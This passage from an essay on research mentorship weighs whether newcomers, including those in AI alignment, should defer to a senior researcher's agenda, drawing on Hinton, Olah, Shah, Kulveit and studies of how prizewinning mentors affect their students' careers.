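If advice that suits most newcomers harms the few best ones, that harm matters more the more unequal research impact is. According to *leogao's Shortform*, impact is extremely long-tailed, so a small share of the work accounts for most of the value, and most well-executed research is useless because it went in the wrong direction.

Suppose that out of 100 newcomers, 95 would each produce one extra unit of value by deferring for three years, and the other five each have an idea worth 50 units. Deferring gains 95 units but puts 250 at risk, so it does more harm than good if each of the five has more than a 38% chance of permanently giving up their idea. The numbers are invented, but the result depends heavily on that chance. One of the five who still believes in their idea after deferring loses only some time. If Kulveit is right about overwriting, though, they may abandon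 the idea because it no longer looks good to them after three years.

Hinton is the best-known advocate of not deferring. In the interview with Ng, he told creative researchers to read a little of the literature, look for something everybody seems to be doing wrong, and keep at it when people object. He recalled sending an explanation of variational methods, which approximate probability calculations that are too hard to do exactly, to a former student, who showed it to some colleagues. They concluded that "either this guy's drunk or he's just stupid". Hinton said that when you think an idea is good and others think it's complete rubbish, that is the sign of a really good idea, unless you're wrong.

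Hinton's argument that people with bad intuitions lose nothing by trusting them assumes that intuitions don't improve with training. It also assumes that they have nothing better to do, when they could do useful work on a problem someone else chose. Shah thought Hinton was wrong to give this advice to beginners, because experts usually forget what being a beginner was like. Even Kulveit, who was arguing against deference, didn't defend it as general advice. He suspected Hinton was basically talking to his past self.

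Hinton is also less hostile to mentors than his slogan suggests. His own advisor gave him the advice about not reading too much. He told new graduate students to find an advisor with beliefs similar to theirs, since advisors give more time and better advice on work they feel deeply about. Choosing such an advisor would avoid question substitution from the start, but an advisor who already agrees with a student is less likely to notice a mistake they share.

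Hinton later gave a more careful version in *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, which the Nobel Prize organisation recorded in December 2024. He said that if an idea seems right to you and contradicts what everyone else believes, you shouldn't give up on it until you've worked out why it's wrong. He added that most such ideas are wrong. A student can follow this rule while working on a mentor's problem by keeping their own idea and testing it when they can. But working out why an idea is wrong takes knowledge that newcomers often lack, and a mentor may be the quickest source of it.

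Olah's *Research Taste Exercises* also reprints two remarks against listening to mentors. The machine-learning researcher Christian Szegedy wrote that he made most of his research errors when he listened to criticism from mentors he respected, and that most of his best work began as ideas that everybody called useless or uninteresting. Sergey Gorbunov advised graduate students not to listen to established researchers at all, though he joked that this advice could be used to overturn itself. He argued that graduate school is the only place where people can fail as often as they need to, and that established researchers have their own agendas.

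Olah saw a lot of truth in Szegedy's remark but warned about survivorship bias. People who ignored their mentors and succeeded are around to give advice, while many of those who ignored their mentors and spent four years on a bad idea have left research. Szegedy's testimony is slightly stronger evidence than a simple success story because he compares times he listened with times he didn't. But he doesn't say how experienced he was each time, and he may have ignored his mentors mostly once he knew enough to do it well. Olah suspected that many PhD students would find it very hard to set their own agenda from the start, while others would thrive.

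Kulveit and Shah have given different estimates of how many newcomers have ideas worth protecting. Kulveit estimated that about 20% of students at one of his projects, the European Summer Program on Rationality, have generally good ideas. The programme is selective and takes students around the end of high school. He said he would often prefer them to think about how their teachers might be confused than to learn that their own ideas are bad. Shah's estimate for incoming AI PhD students at Berkeley was below 5%. They were probably estimating different things, since Shah was using Shevlane's fairly demanding definition of a project idea and Kulveit may have had something looser in mind. Neither had collected a set of early ideas and checked how they turned out.

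They also disagreed about examples. Kulveit thought some of the best early work in alignment had come from people who ignored the usual formula. He cited Wentworth's posts and the paper on mesa-optimizers (trained models that themselves search for ways to achieve a goal, which may differ from the one they were trained on). Shah replied that the paper's junior authors had talked a lot with researchers at MIRI and elsewhere while writing it, so it fitted Shevlane's advice pretty well. Shah knew less about Wentworth, who might not have counted as junior, but agreed that Wentworth would be a good counterexample if he did. Even on Shah's account, the paper is better evidence for talking to senior researchers than for taking a problem from their list.

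Kulveit's advice for promising students was fairly moderate. He said they should learn from the taste of people who are better than they are, or who are about as good and have thought about the subject for longer, but be sceptical and picky about whom they choose. Shah said this sounded much like Shevlane's advice with pickiness added, and he agreed with the addition. Neither Kulveit nor Shah explained how a newcomer with little research taste could tell which senior researchers have it.

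## Learning a mentor's methods without adopting the mentor's questions

A newcomer could also learn from a senior researcher's judgement without joining that person's agenda. They could ask for opinions on many possible problems, find out how researchers choose what to work on, and practise on problems that belong to nobody's agenda. This takes days or weeks instead of years. If it works, it offers much of the benefit of apprenticeship with far less exposure to one person's framing.

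### Olah's exercises

Olah's *Research Taste Exercises* describes ways to get feedback on many more ideas than a researcher could carry out. He expects this feedback to be worse than a real test, but hopes to get orders of magnitude more of it. He calls the post a rough note and says he is hardly an expert, though he thinks such exercises have helped him and the occasional person he has mentored.

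In the simplest exercise, a student lists research ideas and a mentor they respect rates each one from 1 to 10. The student thinks the ratings over, then discusses any they still disagree with. It probably helps if the student rates the ideas first, for the same reason that Nanda has people predict a mentor's advice before hearing it.

In another exercise, the student waits for other researchers to try ideas the student had but didn't pursue, then compares the results with what the student had expected. Someone who brainstorms seriously has tens or hundreds of ideas for each one they try, and others will eventually try some of the rest. Olah admits that it can be uncomfortable to see someone else publish your idea, but the student gets feedback without having to do the project. This feedback is skewed, because failed projects often go unpublished and nobody tries the ideas that seem unpromising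 to everyone.

Olah also suggests interviewing researchers about why they work on their problems and how they pick them. PhD students often use short meetings with visitors to their lab to pitch their own project, and he suspects they would learn more by asking about the visitor's choice of problems. But an interviewee may leave out the main reason, as TsviBT did when people asked him why he worked on decision theory. Olah recommends reading the history of science, where the results of such choices are already known, and asking why some researchers pursued important directions that their contemporaries ignored.

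His last exercise deals with framing directly. Students look for a neighbouring school of researchers with different taste, state the strongest version of its view, and explain why they agree or disagree. For example, a student in an interpretability group might write the best case for ignoring a model's internals and only testing its behaviour. They could then ask someone who does such tests whether they would make the same case. If not, the student has probably been rejecting a weaker view than the one those researchers hold.

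### Thirty ratings or three projects

Suppose a student writes down 30 ideas and rates them, and a mentor then spends a long afternoon rating them too, at about nine minutes each. Their ratings differ a lot on eight ideas, so they discuss those. The mentor knows that other people have already tried three of them, and points out that another three wouldn't help solve the intended problem. For the last two, the mentor just has a bad feeling. The student can check the first six objections fairly quickly, but might have taken months to discover them alone.

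The student could instead finish two or three projects in a year and see how they turn out. This gives real feedback, but very little of it. If someone with good taste picks a successful project 30% of the time and someone with poor taste 10% of the time, the first would fail three times in a row about 34% of the time and the second about 73%. A student who fails three times learns little about their taste from the failures alone, and much more from the details, such as which step was harder than it looked.

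The ratings can't show whether the mentor is right, and some evidence suggests that quick expert judgements of ideas are poor. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) asked 25 natural language processing researchers to predict which of two methods would do better on a set of benchmarks. Five researchers judged each pair, taking about nine minutes each. Their majority vote was right on 48.9% of 45 pairs, no better than chance. Individual researchers agreed with the majority 75% of the time, only slightly more than the roughly 69% expected if all five had guessed at random.

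A language model trained on the results of 6,000 earlier comparisons got 64.4% of the same 45 pairs right, so there was something to learn from past results. However, this is a small test, and predicting which method wins on a benchmark is closer to tactical taste than to choosing a problem.

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) compared expert ratings of research ideas before and after people carried them out. They had 43 researchers each spend about 100 hours on an idea they had not chosen, and other experts reviewed the finished papers. For the 19 ideas that came from people, the correlation between the overall scores before and after was only 0.16. For the 24 from a language model, the correlation was slightly negative. The samples are small and all the ideas concerned ways of prompting language models, so the true correlation for research in general could be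 much higher.

The reviewers' comments help explain the gap. Before the experiments, reviewers often assumed that the method would work. Afterwards, they noticed missing comparisons, heavy computing requirements and methods that didn't generalise. A student learns about these problems by finishing a project, and would mostly not hear about them in an afternoon of ratings.

A student could still become very good at predicting a mentor's ratings without learning to choose good problems. In *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) had two PhD researchers each rate 2,000 ideas by how much they liked them, then trained a separate model on each person's ratings. Each model could tell which of two ideas its researcher preferred almost 80% of the time, although nobody had tried the ideas and the model had no information about whether they would work. A student who learned from ratings alone might likewise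 predict the mentor's preferences accurately and mistake that for good taste, which is why the discussion matters more than the ratings.

But one afternoon probably isn't enough to copy a mentor's personal taste. In *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked seven quantum-algorithm researchers for 15 comparisons each and used them to adjust a model of researchers' general preferences. The model's accuracy on new pairs rose from 68.0% to 69.3%. Two of the researchers also made opposite choices on some of the same pairs. A student who consulted only one of them could easily mistake a personal preference for a fact about the field, so it seems worth showing the list to at least two mentors who disagree.

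### Safeguards

Olah pairs his exercises with remedies for three ways people's taste goes wrong. For people who get too attached to one direction, he recommends spending a week or two listing the other directions that seem most promising, and repeating this every one to two years as needed. He suggests they look at new research, talk to people, and ask what they would work on if they were starting from scratch. If students have absorbed the mentor's view by then, the new list may look a lot like the mentor's agenda, so it would help to keep earlier lists. If a favourite idea is missing from the new list, the student can ask whether they know what was wrong with it or have just stopped thinking about it.

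Other people try to find the perfect problem before they have done any research. Olah advises them to help with someone else's project in an area that interests them, without leading it. This gives them hands-on experience without a long commitment to the topic, and it should be less stressful because the project isn't theirs. He suggests short projects of their own as an alternative.

Olah recommends that students whose interests differ from their group's either move to another group or temporarily adopt the group's interests and try to show good taste within them. He generally favours moving, once the student has thought hard about what they want and found something that excites them. Students who stay and change their own ideas to suit the advisor get little practice at judging which ideas are good, because they are judging which ones the advisor will approve.

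Olah's position overlaps with Shah's, because adopting a group's interests for a limited time is still extending an agenda. But Olah's student knows the arrangement is temporary and plans to move on to something else. A twelve-week fellowship ends the arrangement automatically, whereas someone starting a PhD would have to set an end date and stick to it.

### Firm advice, and plans to break

In *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*, TsviBT suggests that mentors of very motivated mentees experiment with guidance that is firm but as abstract as possible. He compares this to a climbing coach telling a climber to try a wider range of methods instead of saying where to put a foot. The mentee gets a push in roughly the right direction but has to work out the specific steps, and may find some that the mentor didn't know.

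He also thinks mentors should generally not tell people to defer to a particular person on a key question. A mentor who says "trust Alice about whether interpretability matters" also teaches the mentee to settle that question by trusting someone. If Alice turns out to be wrong, the mentee will probably look for someone else to trust. TsviBT's reading list is harder to reconcile with this advice, since he recommends Yudkowsky's less mathematical writing on alignment and suggests not reading much more. He tells people to study what others have learned while doubting their background conclusions, but a newcomer who has read mainly one author may have trouble identifying those conclusions.

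TsviBT wants newcomers to spend much of their time proposing complete plans for safe advanced AI and then breaking them. Lauro Langosco describes how to do this in *An exercise to build intuitions on AGI risk*. He designed the exercise as a substitute for the feedback that other scientists get from experiments, since nobody can yet experiment on the kind of AI that worries him. In the builder phase, participants write a short plan they think has a decent chance of avoiding disaster. In the breaker phase, they take the part that seems weakest, fill in concrete details, and look for one or two flaws that would make the plan fail. They then repair the plan or start again.

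In Langosco's example, the plan is to build an "oracle", an AI that only makes predictions and never acts, so that it has no reason to work against people. The participant then imagines that six months later a rival company builds an AI that does act. Even if the oracle is perfectly safe, the plan doesn't include a way to prevent the rival's AI from causing a catastrophe. So the participant changes the plan to have the oracle warn of dangerous projects elsewhere and predict which arguments would persuade the rival to stop, and must then look for flaws in the new version too.

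People can do all this without learning anything. Langosco warns that someone who never believed the plan won't be surprised when it fails, and that someone who lists many far-fetched flaws won't really believe in any of them. He asks participants to set aside what experts think while they form their own view, but also to show others their plan, because anyone can devise a plan whose flaws they can't find.

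TsviBT recommends doing this five or ten times as much as people otherwise would, and starting with whole plans, because those who work only on components don't learn to spot shell games. In a shell game, a plan looks workable only because its hardest part keeps moving to whichever component nobody is examining. Abram Demski gives a related reason in *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*. Alignment has a list of established subproblems but no specific plan that fits them all together, so a newcomer who picks one can't be confident that solving it would help. Trying to build a whole plan gives them some idea of what a solution would have to fit into.

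A commenter objected that constant breaking pushes people toward a small, contorted set of solutions. Suppose developers reward an AI for approaching a diamond. It might learn to want diamonds, or it might learn to want the reward itself. The commenter thought that players tend to conclude from the second possibility that simple reward training is hopeless, when they could study which conditions produce each result. Demski replied that the builder can make this very argument, and that the fault may be in how people play. That seems right, but newcomers are the most likely to play badly. The feedback also consists entirely of arguments, so nobody will challenge an assumption that everyone in the room shares.

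### Wentworth's workshops

Wentworth tried to teach general research skills more systematically as a mentor at MATS in summer 2022. In *MATS Models*, he describes three weeks of training in which participants practised on material from many fields. In one exercise, they took a technical paper on an unfamiliar subject, stopped after each sentence of the abstract, and gave a concrete example of what it might mean. A partner was supposed to complain whenever the example was too vague, but Wentworth found that almost nobody complained enough.

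In another exercise, participants took a concept such as stable equilibrium, found three examples unlike any they had thought of before, and used the concept to look for what was interesting about each. They also estimated how long each part of a program would take to run, then ran the program and could check their estimates almost immediately.

In his conjecture workshop, one person tried to turn an intuition into a mathematical claim while a partner helped them articulate it. The partner could ask for examples and repeat the idea back, but could not suggest solutions or argue about whether the idea was right, because a partner can easily replace a half-formed idea with their own by accident. A mentor who worked this way would teach a method without changing the student's question.

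Wentworth was less neutral about which problems people should end up with. About 15 participants built an "alignment game tree", a huge nested list of strategies, the ways each might fail, possible repairs, and the ways those might fail. He wanted them to notice which obstacles kept recurring, because he thought most newcomers waste years on dead ends and less valuable subproblems. He hoped they would arrive sooner at subproblems like his own, ontology identification, which roughly means finding where an AI's internal model of the world represents the things people care about.

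He argued that the problem's importance was not just a matter of taste, since he, Paul Christiano and Scott Garrabrant had all reached it by very different routes. This is some evidence that the problem is central, though all three belonged to a small research community with many shared assumptions. If participants reached it too, they might have found a real obstacle or picked up their mentor's idea of what counts as one. A mentor with a very different agenda could help distinguish these explanations by running the same exercise and seeing where the participants ended up.

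Wentworth didn't know how often people would need to repeat the exercises, or whether the skills would last at all, although participants said they got a lot out of doing them once. To produce researchers with skills like his own, he thought he would need more like a year, with much more technical study and practice on famous unsolved problems. He had spent at least a month trying to solve each of several such problems, including how to factor large numbers quickly. This practice isn't part of any alignment mentor's agenda, but it trains people to attack hard problems that someone has already identified, so it may do less to help them find new ones.

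He also doubted that advice could teach people to choose problems. In *Principles for Alignment/Agency Projects*, he told researchers to work on the most important problems in the field, but expected most of those who weren't already convinced to learn this "the hard way", as he had.

### Judgement without content

Olah raises the main objection to separating judgement from subject matter in his own post: "You can't have research taste in a vacuum." He thinks people need both theoretical knowledge and close experience of research. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) likewise argues that taste comes from having seen enough work up close to know what is good.

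Some parts of problem choice do seem separable. *Teaching Practically Relevant Research Problem Formulation in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a method for teaching students to formulate a research problem before they carry out a project. The method helped students make vague proposals clearer. But a clear problem may still not be worth solving. To judge that, a student needs the knowledge and hands-on experience that Shah thought newcomers lack, and these differ between fields. TsviBT's analogy of a climbing coach also assumes that the student is already climbing.

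Newcomers don't have to learn the subject matter from one mentor, though, or spend years on it. A newcomer could spend three months helping on an interpretability project and three more with a group that tests models' behaviour, and ask people from both to rate the same list of ideas. The newcomer would know less about either agenda than someone who had spent the whole time on it, and might miss flaws a specialist would see. But they would have heard competent people disagree about what is worth doing, and have enough experience of both kinds of work to start judging who was right.

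## Do senior scientists pass on judgement, or only topics and reputation?

Few people doubt that the students of eminent scientists tend to do well, but their success could have several causes. They may have learned how to choose problems, a skill they can use wherever they go next. Or they may have inherited a productive topic or a famous person's support, in which case their success is weak evidence that they choose problems well.

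Students who learned judgement from a mentor should do well on problems the mentor never worked on, while students who inherited a topic should do best by staying on it. Students who benefit from a mentor's reputation should be ahead from the start, especially if the mentor is already famous.

### What laureates remember

Hans Krebs, who won a Nobel Prize in 1953 for working out a central part of how cells get energy from food, wrote about scientific lineages in a 1967 essay and a 1981 memoir. In a passage from the memoir, reprinted in Today in Science History's *Sir Hans Adolf Krebs Quotes*, he wrote of distinguished teachers, "Above all, what they teach is high standards." Krebs thought that people judge themselves by comparison, so someone with mediocre colleagues easily comes to believe they are excellent, and that working near a great scientist corrects this. According to a second-hand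 account in CPS Global's *The Scientific Temper*, he also thought that such company passes on "a general scientific spirit", which is harder to get elsewhere than facts are.

High standards are only part of strategic taste. A student who knows what first-rate work looks like will probably drop a mediocre idea sooner, but still has to come up with a better one.

Krebs's early career is more informative than his advice. In early 1926 he became a paid assistant to the biochemist Otto Warburg in Berlin, where, according to the encyclopedia entry *Krebs, Hans Adolf*, he learned Warburg's methods for measuring how fast slices of living tissue respire and break down sugar. Warburg had devised them to compare cancer cells with normal ones. Warburg was interested in how cells break substances down, but when Krebs began his own research in Freiburg, he used tissue slices to study how the body makes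 urea. ChemistryViews describes urea synthesis as one of the biggest mysteries in biochemistry in 1930.

So Krebs applied Warburg's method to a different question, a decision ChemistryViews calls lucky. It's hard to say whether Warburg had taught him to recognise a good question or had just given him a powerful technique that happened to suit one.

In *Scientific Elite*, the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman followed the careers of all the Americans who won Nobel Prizes between 1907 and 1972, and interviewed 41 of the 56 then living in the United States. She found that ten laureates had between them trained 30 of the 71 American laureates whose training she examined. On her account, these mentors helped talented students identify big, risky problems and encouraged them to work on those problems. Such guidance is much closer to teaching strategic taste than what Krebs described.

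Zuckerman also describes how laureate mentors gave successful students privileged access to research opportunities, and later nominated them for the Nobel Prize and lobbied for them, often strenuously. A laureate who learned to choose problems from another laureate may also owe the prize partly to that mentor's nomination and lobbying.

Robert Kanigel's book *Apprentice to Genius* follows one chain of mentors through four generations of research on drugs and brain chemistry. It begins with Bernard Brodie, who had no such lineage. Brodie hired Julius Axelrod as a technician, Axelrod trained Solomon Snyder, and Snyder trained Candace Pert. In excerpts reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Apprentice to Genius* (2021), colleagues remember that Brodie saw no need to become an expert in a field before working in it. He preferred questioning colleagues to reading journals, and his questions were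 so simple that he could seem ignorant. One admirer said Brodie would end up asking "just the questions you should have asked ten years ago". An apprentice who watched him could learn a way of finding problems that would work in almost any field.

But Martin Zatz, who had worked in Axelrod's lab, stressed the practical advantages of belonging to such a chain, telling Kanigel that you don't get anywhere "unless you're in one". The people in this chain also fought over credit. According to Kirkus Reviews (1986), Axelrod was furious at having to share credit for a major discovery about how the liver breaks down drugs, and Pert felt she deserved a share of Snyder's credit for finding the opiate receptor. This makes a student's record harder to interpret, because the mentor may have received some of the recognition for the student's good decisions.

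All this testimony comes from successful people or those around them. For every laureate a great scientist trained, there may be twenty students who had ordinary careers, and nobody wrote a book about what they learned. If those students also remember high standards and bold questions, those lessons don't explain why the laureates won. Laureates also look back over decades, knowing which of their mentor's habits turned out well. If Polanyi was right that apprentices learn rules they can't state, laureates may be unable to say what they learned.

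Counting who trained whom doesn't rely on memory, but it has other problems. In an interview with Web of Stories, the laureate Christian de Duve describes a chart in the laboratory of the nineteenth-century chemist Justus von Liebig that traces Nobel winners back to Liebig through their teachers. De Duve credits Hugo Theorell with three laureates among his pupils and Cori with six, but he includes himself in both groups, so the total is eight people, not nine. Most scientists have several teachers, and anyone drawing such a chart can follow whichever one was famous. The chart also works backwards from the winners, so it leaves out everyone else their teachers taught.

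### Future prizewinners and their students

A better comparison would include ordinary students and mentors. *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields* (Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi, 2020) uses records of 37,157 mentors and protégés in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics, who together published more than a million papers between 1960 and 2017. The researchers identified the mentors, mostly PhD advisors, from dissertation records and online academic family trees.

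The main difficulty is that talented students seek out talented mentors. Assigning students to mentors at random would solve this, but could also harm their careers. Ma and colleagues instead looked for mentors who would later win a scientific prize, and compared them with mentors who looked the same at the time but never won one. They matched the two groups on 11 attributes:

- discipline, topic expertise, gender and year of first publication;
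- number of papers, citations, h-index and the average impact factor of their journals;
- number of students, number of coauthors and the rank of their university.

They matched attributes that change over time, such as citations, year by year until the future winner's first prize. A student choosing between two matched mentors would have had little reason to prefer one, so the two groups should have attracted similar students. But the future winners presumably already had whatever ability later led to the prize, and could have been teaching it.

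Ma and colleagues then looked at students who had graduated before their mentor won a prize. These students were 5.2 times as likely as students of the matched mentors to win a prize themselves, and 4.4 times as likely to be members of the US National Academy of Sciences. Some might have benefited from a mentor who was about to become famous, so the researchers repeated the comparison with students who had graduated at least ten years before the prize. The figures barely changed, at 5.7 and 4.3.

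A regression that compared students within matched groups gave a smaller figure. Students of future prizewinners were about 2.1 times as likely to win a prize, and the standard error implies a range of roughly 1.5 to 2.9. They were 1.4 times as likely to be elected to the academy.

The mentors' apparent effect falls from 5.2 to 2.1 when the regression adjusts for the students' citations, their number of coauthors and whether they had a prizewinning coauthor, among other things. Some of these adjustments remove differences unrelated to the mentor. But a mentor who taught a student to choose better problems would also have raised that student's citations, so adjusting for citations removes part of the mentor's effect. The fall therefore doesn't mean that most of the apparent effect was an illusion. The true effect could be larger than 2.1, or smaller if the matching missed important differences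 between the students.

Early in their careers, students of future prizewinners received about 28 citations a year, compared with 37 for students of the matched mentors, and had fewer papers and coauthors. They took the lead only about ten years after graduating. The two groups' first jobs had been at universities of almost exactly the same rank.

So anyone who compared the two groups after five years would have concluded that the ordinary mentors were better. People who evaluate alignment fellowships face much the same problem. MATS reports its fellows' papers and citations after four years, which would have been too early to see the order reverse in these older sciences. AI research moves faster than chemistry did in 1970, so the reversal might come sooner, but nobody knows how much sooner.

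In the regression, students whose work had more impact were more likely to win prizes, so a slow start isn't a good sign for any particular student. Early records can mislead in comparisons between mentors, because a mentor who gives students safe problems can produce a better record for the first several years.

Future prizewinners may well have started their students on riskier or less fashionable problems, as Zuckerman's laureates did. Ma and colleagues suggest that the scientific community took longer to recognise the value of their work. The slow start also makes one version of the reputation explanation less plausible, because a mentor's name should help most when a student is unknown and looking for a first job, and these students had no advantage then.

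### Success away from the mentor's topics

Many people, seemingly including mentors, assume that a star scientist's students succeed by becoming the next stars of the same topic. Ma and colleagues cite an earlier study of 62 highly productive mentors, most of whom named as their most successful protégés people whose careers were essentially identical to their own.

The career records contradict this. Ma and colleagues found that students did better the more their topics differed from their mentor's, and worse the larger the share of their papers they wrote with the mentor.

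The researchers report the second result as a change in the log odds (the logarithm of the odds) of winning a prize. The odds are the chance of winning divided by the chance of not winning. According to the text of the paper, going from no papers with the mentor to all papers with the mentor lowers the log odds by 1.5, which makes the odds about 78% lower. The paper's regression table gives a larger drop of about 2.8, which would make the odds about 94% lower. Few people go from one extreme to the other, though. A student who wrote 40% of their papers with the mentor instead of 20% would have odds about 26% lower using the smaller figure, or 43% lower using the larger one.

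Students gain from having a particular mentor and also from moving away from that mentor's work. Both results make sense if the mentor teaches a skill that works on other topics. Someone who has learned to find promising questions can use that skill in an area where many good questions remain. On the mentor's own topic, the mentor may have already answered the best ones, and other scientists are likely to give the mentor most of the credit for answering the rest. If mentors passed on only a productive topic, students who left it would give up their main advantage, and we'd expect them to do worse.

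Ma and colleagues make roughly this argument, but their explanation includes more than research taste. They suggest that future prizewinners teach tacit knowledge, which can include how to select problems, frame questions, respond to reviewers, and present results competently and stylishly. A student who had learned to write memorable papers would also do well on new topics. Winning a prize doesn't show whether someone was unusually good at choosing problems or at explaining the answers.

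Career length could also explain the coauthorship result. Suppose two students each publish five papers during their PhD, all with their advisor. One then leaves research, and the other publishes 95 more papers without the advisor. The first has written 100% of their papers with the advisor and the second only 5%. The second is also far more likely to win a prize, because they had a longer career in which to win one. The regression adjusts for the student's citation impact, which should capture part of this, but the listed controls don't include the number of papers the student wrote. Topics have a similar problem, because people with long careers have more time to move away from what they worked on as students. Success may also give people more freedom to change topics.

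These results are compatible with starting on a mentor's problem. The measures cover the papers a student went on to publish, so someone could spend a whole PhD extending the advisor's agenda and still end up with very different topics. Students who followed Shah's advice to defer for about three years would show this pattern if they then became independent. The results are much less encouraging for anyone who keeps deferring.

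### Habits that carry over

If mentors pass on ways of working, students should resemble them in more than subject matter. In *The Longevity of Innovation*, Lin, Risha and colleagues (2026) studied one such habit, how readily scientists move into new fields.

They measured how fast each person's number of fields grew with their number of papers, rather than the raw number of fields, because people who publish more papers tend to cover more fields. The number of fields a scientist has entered grows roughly in proportion to their number of papers raised to some power β. The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon had a β of 0.72, so each time he doubled his number of papers, his number of fields grew by about 65%. The physicist Giovanni Abbiendi had a β of 0.23, so his grew by only about 17% per doubling.

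Among 87,840 scientists whose advisors are known, people tended to have a β similar to their advisor's. Advisors who kept moving into new fields tended to have students who did the same, and specialists tended to have students who specialised. Lin and colleagues interpret this as advisors passing their research style on to their students.

This is closer to strategic taste than shared topics are, because β describes how someone moves between problems, regardless of which problems they are. A student could have the same β as their advisor without sharing any fields with them. Brodie, who habitually wandered into new areas, would have a high β, and so would an apprentice who had the same habit but moved into different areas.

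The finding also gives critics of apprenticeship a reason for concern, because students of specialists seem to pick up narrowness just as students of generalists pick up breadth. Lin and colleagues also found that the reference a scientist cites most tends to be one they encountered early in their career, probably because of their training. Generalists were less attached to these early references than specialists. So training may give people a particular set of starting points, which those who keep changing fields seem more likely to replace.

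Generalists tended to do more original work. Lin and colleagues measured originality by disruption, which is high when later researchers cite a paper without also citing the earlier work it built on. The chance of publishing a highly disruptive paper fell with age for everyone, but generalists late in their careers were about as likely to publish one as specialists starting theirs. Generalists published fewer papers a year, so a programme that judged its students by publication counts would tend to prefer specialists.

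The resemblance has other possible causes. Students and advisors usually work in the same discipline, and some disciplines cover more ground than others. Students who like variety may also choose advisors who do too. Lin and colleagues found that the resemblance was slightly weaker for students an advisor took on later, and for pairs with a larger difference in career age. We'd expect this if the habit depends on close contact and busy senior advisors have less time for each student. But it could also be because generalists became rarer during the twentieth century, so an advisor trained in 1930 would differ from a student trained in 1970 however closely they worked together.

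### Professors expelled from German universities

In all these studies, students and mentors chose each other. *Quality Matters* (Waldinger, 2010) studies a case in which a government removed professors for reasons unrelated to how good their students were.

In April 1933 the Nazi government passed a law to expel Jewish and "politically unreliable" people from the civil service, which included most university professors. In 1933 and 1934, 41 of Germany's 224 mathematics professors (about 18%) lost their posts. Of the two leading departments, Göttingen lost ten of its 17 professors and Berlin lost five of 13, while Hamburg and several others lost none.

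Waldinger collected data on all 690 people who received a mathematics PhD from a German university between 1923 and 1938. He rated each professor by citations to their papers published in top journals from 1925 to 1932, and averaged these ratings to measure a department's quality. He then compared changes in students' outcomes in departments that lost professors with changes elsewhere over the same years. Because the comparison looks only at changes, it allows for permanent differences between departments, such as Göttingen having always attracted strong students.

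Faculty quality turned out to matter a lot. Raising it by one standard deviation had the following effects:

| Outcome | Average for all students | Effect of one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Published the dissertation in a top journal | 24% | +13 percentage points |
| Became a full professor | 19% | +10 percentage points |
| Received any lifetime citations | 30% | +16 percentage points |
| Number of lifetime citations | 11 | +6.3 |

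Times Higher Education's *A lesson from history* (2010) adds that students of highly cited supervisors were the worst affected. Waldinger also ruled out the possibility that students suffered merely because each remaining professor had more of them to teach.

This is the best evidence here that good senior researchers cause their students to do better. Selection could still play a small part, because German students often changed universities, and strong ones may have stopped moving to Göttingen after 1933. But students typically spent about three years on their thesis, so most who finished in 1934 or 1935 had probably chosen their department before the dismissals.

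However, the causal evidence concerns a department's quality, and Waldinger didn't measure what the students learned. Professors at Göttingen could have taught them to recognise important problems, but they could also have taught them mathematics, suggested good thesis topics, or recommended them for jobs. Most of the expelled professors left Germany quickly and could no longer do any of this. Students who lost a supervisor halfway through a thesis also suffered a disruption, which is different from never having had a good supervisor.

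Waldinger's companion study, *Peer Effects in Science*, used the same kind of dismissals and found that professors who kept their jobs did not become less productive when they lost good colleagues in their department. If students had suffered because the whole department was in chaos or short of money, the remaining professors should have suffered too. So the students seem to have lost something that established researchers no longer needed from their local colleagues.

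That could have been because of training, which professors had already had, or because of contacts. In the same study, professors' productivity depended strongly on the quality of their coauthors, and Waldinger suggests that local colleagues matter more to young researchers because they don't yet have a network elsewhere. A student at Göttingen in 1934 had lost both their teachers and the people who would have introduced them to other mathematicians.

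### How far reputation explains it

Li, Aste and colleagues (2019), in *Early coauthorship with top scientists predicts success in academic careers*, make the strongest case for contacts. They studied 22,601 researchers in cell biology, chemistry, neuroscience and physics, all with careers of at least twenty years, and recorded whether each had written a paper with a top scientist within three years of their first publication. Top scientists were the 5% most cited in the discipline that year.

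Most of the researchers had not been in the top tenth of their peers on any of three measures during those three years: papers, citations and the prestige of their institutions. In this group, 27.2% of those with a top coauthor had become top scientists by their twentieth year, compared with 15.7% of those without one. Among researchers in the top tenth on all three measures, more than three quarters became top scientists, and having a top coauthor made no difference.

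Li and colleagues also paired researchers who had similar institutions, numbers of papers and early citations, but only one of whom had an early top coauthor. In physics, those with the top coauthor averaged 394 citations over twenty years, against 288 for the others. The gap remained after they excluded papers from the first three years. The researchers with an early top coauthor also later wrote more papers with other top scientists. Li and colleagues describe this as the rich getting richer, with one opportunity leading to the next.

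If one paper with a famous coauthor can have this effect, judgement is probably not the main thing the junior researcher gained. But the apparent effect of one paper may come from several years of training. Li and colleagues chose three years because that is about the length of a PhD, and the famous coauthor was probably often the student's supervisor.

The size of the effect is also uncertain. Going from 15.7% to 27.2% doubles the odds of becoming a top scientist. But when Li and colleagues adjusted for early citations, papers and institutional prestige in a regression, the odds were only 14% to 19% higher, depending on the discipline. Much of the simple difference therefore seems to come from other advantages that people with famous coauthors already had.

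*Early-career factors largely determine the future impact of prominent researchers* (Krauss, Danús and Sales-Pardo, 2023) covers 100 of the world's most prominent researchers in eight fields. Over 95% of them had at least one of four advantages in their first five years, such as a job at a top university or a prominent coauthor. This fits the reputation explanation, but the sample leaves out researchers who never became prominent, many of whom may have had the same advantages.

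Reputation can't explain Ma and colleagues' results as easily, because they compared students of future prizewinners with students of other mentors who were equally well known at the time of the training. Any advantage from a mentor's name and contacts should have been about the same for both groups, but the students of future prizewinners did better over their careers.

A mentor's reputation could still have helped later. A student who graduated fifteen years before their mentor's prize got no help from it when looking for a first job. But twenty years into the student's career, the mentor could be nominating people for prizes, as Zuckerman's laureates did. Ma and colleagues argue that these students had made their own names by then. That is probably true of their scientific work, but the mentor could still have helped them go from excellent researcher to prizewinner.

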